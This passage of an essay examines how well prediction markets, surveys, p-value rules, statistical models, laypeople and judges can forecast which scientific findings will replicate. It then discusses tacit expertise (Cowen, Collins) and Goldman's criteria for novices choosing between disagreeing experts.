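For *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) chose 44 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration was about to repeat. They asked psychologists, from graduate students to professors, how likely each study was to replicate, meaning that the new result would be statistically significant and in the same direction. Each psychologist then received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating should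 buy its contract at 55 cents, which pushes the price up. The final price is therefore a joint forecast. About 45 people traded in each of two rounds.

Of the 41 replications that were complete when Dreber and colleagues wrote, 16 succeeded. The final market price, which predicted success if it was above 50 cents and failure if it was below, was right for 29 of them, or 71%. The average survey answer was right for 23 out of 40, or 58%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and predicting that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time, slightly better than the survey. But choosing that prediction would have required knowing that most of the studies would fail, and the traders expected just over half to succeed.

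Forecasters did best on 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* that Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated in a 2018 project. Thirteen replicated, and the survey and the prediction market were each right about 18. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects, including this one. About half replicated, and the markets were right about 73% of them and the surveys about 66%. The markets' forecasts of failure were much more reliable than their forecasts of success. Of the 31 findings forecast to fail, 28 did, while 47 of the 72 forecast to replicate did.

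Nobody could have predicted every result correctly, because a replication with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will still miss one real effect in ten (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*). People's scores also depend on how replication is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares 13 ways of deciding whether a finding has replicated, and the replication rate ranges from 29% to 75% depending on which is used.

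### A one-line rule

The forecasters had read the papers, and many of them knew the field. Gordon and colleagues' data allow a comparison with someone who looks only at the p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the original. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and weaker ones 28% of the time. These percentages imply that about 34 of the 46 strong findings replicated and about 41 of the 57 weaker ones did not. Someone who predicted success for every strong finding and failure for every weaker one would therefore have been correct on about 75 of the 103, and the markets did no better than that.

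The market prices still correlated more strongly with the outcomes than the two p-value categories did (0.58 versus 0.46), because traders can price a slightly doubtful finding higher than a very doubtful one. But traders could also see the p-values, so some of their apparent scientific judgement may have come from applying the same p-value rule.

Altmejd and colleagues trained a more elaborate statistical model on 131 replications. The most useful of its dozens of features were the original p-value, the effect size and the statistical power, which depends on the sample size. The model correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 70% of findings outside its training data, while always predicting failure would have been right for 57%. It also used whether a finding was a simple effect or an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Only 8 of 41 interactions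 replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. They registered the model's predictions for Camerer's 21 experiments in advance, and 71% were right. The researchers who traded on the same experiments did better, at 86%, but the difference is only three experiments.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests have been less encouraging for human forecasters. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) chose classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) chose claims from papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed, and completed 29 sufficiently large replications. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The third column is the score from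 giving the same answer for every claim, using whichever answer turns out to be right more often.

| Findings | Replicated | Same answer every time | Survey | Market | Statistical rule or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 16 of 41 | 61% | 58% | 71% | – |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 13 of 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| Four projects combined, including both above | About half | 51% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
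| COVID-19 preprints | 19 of 29 | 66% | 72% | 69% | 76% |
| Classic experiments | 16 of 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% | – |

For the COVID-19 preprints, the market's organisers set each opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices were right for 22 of the 29 claims, and the final prices, after trading, were right for 20. A difference of two claims could easily be luck, but the traders didn't add much accuracy.

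The largest project of this kind is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, made either by trading or by discussion in small groups, and checks them against 37 large replications. The traders were right 68% to 76% of the time and the groups 59% to 78%, depending on how the researchers combined people's answers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of the 164 papers that SCORE retested replicated, so these scores are probably well above what someone would get by always giving the same answer.

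SCORE also tested whether computers could predict which claims would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that their automated systems couldn't. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes mixed results from a public competition. Giving every claim a 50% chance of replicating earns a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. None of the ten teams beat this score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. In the second round, 78% of the claims that the models rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest.

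So published papers contain usable cues, but a formula that works on one set of findings may not work on another. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE. The third used claims about health behaviour, and the models were too confident about those. A cue can also stop working once people know about it. Altmejd and colleagues found that longer papers replicated less often, but if journals began to reject long papers for this reason, scientists could shorten their papers without doing better research.

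### What laypeople can tell

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested 233 people without a doctorate in psychology, recruited through social media, an online work site and a first-year psychology course in Amsterdam. Everyone read short descriptions of 27 well-known findings and predicted whether each would replicate. The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other 110 also saw how strong the original evidence was and were right 67% of the time.

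The strength of evidence was expressed as a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible sizes of the effect. For example, people might read that the Bayes factor was 4.6, and that this was "moderate evidence". They didn't have to calculate anything or know any statistics, yet one such sentence nearly doubled the margin by which they beat chance.

The findings came from two of the projects that Gordon and colleagues analysed. Across those two projects, researchers' average survey answers were correct for 34 of 45 findings, or 76%. That is better than the laypeople's 67%, but the comparison favours the researchers. Averaging many answers cancels out some individual mistakes, whereas Hoogeveen and colleagues scored each layperson's answers separately. The researchers could also read the original papers and the plans for the replications.

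### Plausibility, experience and formal cues

The laypeople who saw only descriptions had little to go on except whether a finding sounded plausible. Their 59% accuracy suggests that plausibility helps somewhat in predicting replication, and Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. This may be partly because journal editors prefer surprising results and accept weaker evidence for them, as the editor did in the imaginary journal with 1,000 submissions.

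A reader can use Bayes' rule to combine a claim's plausibility with a formal cue such as its p-value. Among Gordon and colleagues' 103 findings, p-values of 0.005 or less were about three times as common in findings that replicated as in those that didn't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3. For p-values above 0.005, the ratio was about 0.4. Suppose a reader thinks a surprising claim has a one in four chance of replicating, or odds of 1 to 3. A p-value of 0.005 or less should raise that chance to about 50%, and a higher one should lower it to about 12%. This assumes that p-values are equally informative for plausible and implausible claims, which nobody has established.

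A benefit from experience is harder to find. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert on a topic, the survey's accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. That change amounts to only three findings, and self-rated expertise may be a poor measure of actual expertise, but the result gives no sign that specialists had useful intuitions about their own subjects.

Marcoci and colleagues made a more careful comparison. Their experienced participants were mainly graduate students and researchers, who had published eight papers on average, and their beginners were American undergraduates. On a quiz about statistics and research methods, the experienced participants scored 11.9 out of 22 and the beginners 6.6. After discussing each claim, experienced participants correctly judged whether it would replicate 61% of the time, and beginners 69%. Answering that every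 claim would replicate would have been correct about 66% of the time.

These results are awkward for both sides of the argument. Polanyi's view suggests that years of reading and doing research should have improved the experienced group's judgement. Yudkowsky's suggests that people who know more about statistics should judge better, but quiz scores barely correlated with accuracy. The simple rule based on p-values did better than either group, so a formal cue can be useful even when general knowledge of statistics isn't. People may know that weak evidence is unreliable and still let an interesting topic or a persuasive colleague sway them, whereas a rule applies equally to every paper.

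However, the experiment covered only 29 outcomes, and hardly any participants were specialists in topics such as Italian jokes about lockdown. Thirteen of the replications used existing rather than new data, which may have made their outcomes harder to predict. On the other 16, experienced groups were right 72% of the time and beginners 63%. A better test would ask specialists and statistically trained outsiders about the same narrow field, with enough replications to detect a difference in their accuracy.

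There is also some evidence that people notice things that computers miss. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets in which people traded alongside computer programs trained on 402 earlier replications. These mixed markets did at least as well as markets of programs alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. The evidence is weak because each field had only five findings.

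### Whether judges notice a flawed study

A successful replication doesn't show that a claim is true. If people who eat wholemeal bread also smoke less, many studies may find that they have fewer heart attacks, even if the bread does nothing to prevent them. To judge such a claim, a reader has to notice what is wrong with the design.

In 1993, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that federal judges must decide whether an expert's scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and many states adopted similar rules. Most judges have studied law rather than science. One standard the court suggested was whether a theory is falsifiable, but when Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state judges, only about 6% could clearly explain what that means.

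In 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff published an experiment with 144 judges in Florida. Each judge read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about a study of how sexualised material affects men's behaviour towards women. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version with no control group, with a confounder, or with an assistant who knew what each man had seen and could have influenced him. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

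Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither flaws in the study nor its publication in a journal clearly affected their decisions or their ratings of it. Judges with some scientific training were somewhat better at telling the sound study from a flawed one.

There were eight versions of the study, so only about 18 judges read each, and about three of those would have admitted the testimony. Numbers this small could have hidden a moderate effect on admission. The judges may also have had legal reasons to exclude the testimony, however good the study was. Their ratings of the study's quality are harder to explain in these ways, because judges who understood the purpose of a control group should have rated a study without one lower.

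The result for trained judges agrees with the teaching experiments, in which students who learned about research methods got better at noticing such flaws. But Kovera and McAuliff couldn't assign judges to scientific training at random, and those who had chosen to take science courses may already have been more interested in evidence.

### How a literature fits together

The judges saw one study on its own, whereas a specialist also knows how it fits with the rest of her field. In Marginal Revolution's *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that every scientific literature has "an undercurrent of tacit knowledge" that published papers don't directly express. Specialists know which papers their colleagues have stopped taking seriously, often without a published refutation. They also know why a single paper with a striking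 result may not prove much, and what sort of result would change researchers' minds. In Cowen's view, someone who cites papers without knowing these things doesn't understand the science.

Collins and his colleagues have made a similar argument about Thabo Mbeki. In 1999, as president of South Africa, Mbeki told parliament that, according to a large scientific literature, the HIV drug AZT was dangerously toxic. Such papers existed, and he could read them on the internet, but he could not have learned from the papers alone that specialists no longer took the case against the drug seriously.

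This example shows what inside knowledge can add, but an outsider could have reached the right answer another way. In a trial published in 1994, researchers randomly gave pregnant women with HIV either AZT or a placebo. About 8% of the babies in the AZT group became infected, compared with about 26% in the placebo group. Someone who understood why random allocation matters could have seen that this trial deserved more weight than many papers about possible harms, though she would first have had to find it.

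Cowen doesn't think inside knowledge has to remain tacit. He suggests that leading researchers talk through how their fields work and publish the recordings, and he says outsiders can learn some of this knowledge by asking around. In Collins's terms, he treats much of it as relational knowledge, which people could spell out with more effort. He also admits that his standard is somewhat unfair, because outsiders can't easily check whether a person has this understanding.

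He also offers no evidence that people who have it are right more often. The replication forecasts provide some, since many of the traders knew which findings their colleagues doubted, and in most projects the traders did somewhat better than someone giving the same answer every time. But a field's insiders can share a mistake. If they dismiss a paper because it contradicts what they all believe, someone who learns to think like them will dismiss it too.

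### A sociologist answers as a physicist

Collins and Robert Evans call fluency in a field's language "interactional expertise" and the ability to do its work "contributory expertise". A sociologist who spends years with plumbers may learn to discuss a heating system as a plumber would without being able to install one. They think people gain this fluency only by talking with practitioners, so it is tacit knowledge of the field's language rather than of its craft.

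Collins tried to show that he understood gravitational-wave physics even though he had never done any. By the mid-2000s, he had been talking to physicists in the field for more than 30 years. One of them wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. Nine physicists in the field then compared the two sets of answers and tried to identify which came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

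Collins was asked whether a detector with two arms could pick up an imaginary wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. He replied that this would depend on the direction of the source, because from some directions the wave would affect both arms equally. To give this answer, he had to understand how the detector works, not just memorise answers.

In related experiments, colour-blind people could usually pass as having normal colour vision, but people with normal vision were much worse at passing as colour-blind. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colours, so the result supports the idea that fluency comes from conversation and not from having the ability itself.

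Passing such a test is weaker evidence that someone can judge claims. The physicists compared Collins's answers with those of another member of their field, not with the truth. In 1904, a fluent believer in N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist, might have passed the same kind of test if other believers had marked his answers. The questions also had answers that physicists already agreed on, whereas judging claims requires telling which new ones will last. For example, in March 2014 a team using the BICEP2 telescope announced signs of gravitational waves from the very early universe, and within a year it was clear that dust in our galaxy could explain the signal. A fair test would have asked Collins, several physicists and some outsiders how likely the claim was to hold up, and repeated this with many other announcements.

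Fluency might still help in such a test. A person who can talk to physicists as an equal can ask which part of an experiment worries them and understand the reply. Peer review often depends on this fluency, since a reviewer may never have done the kind of experiment the paper describes.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Most people have no time to become fluent in a field. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Suppose the baker hears one heart specialist say that wholemeal bread prevents heart attacks and another say that it doesn't. Goldman described five kinds of evidence that she could use:

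- She can listen to them argue. She may not be able to assess their premises, but she can notice if one keeps answering the other's objections and the other has no reply. The better debater may still be wrong.
- She can find out how many other experts agree with each of them.
- She can look at what other experts think of the two, including their qualifications.
- She can look for interests and biases, such as money from a milling company.
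- She can check how often each has been right before.

Goldman warned against just counting the experts on each side. Followers who believe whatever a guru tells them will agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Followers' agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong, though they don't have to be completely independent of him. The baker may find it hard to tell whether a hundred cardiologists have each examined the evidence or have all read the same textbook.

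Goldman thought that past accuracy might be the novice's best guide. A novice can't follow the calculations behind a prediction of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. Heart specialists seldom make predictions that she could check so easily, and Cowen's insiders seldom write theirs down. Replication projects could provide a record of how accurate individual scientists' forecasts are. The baker would need to see about 50 forecasts from a scientist who is right 70% of the time to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that scientist from one who is guessing.
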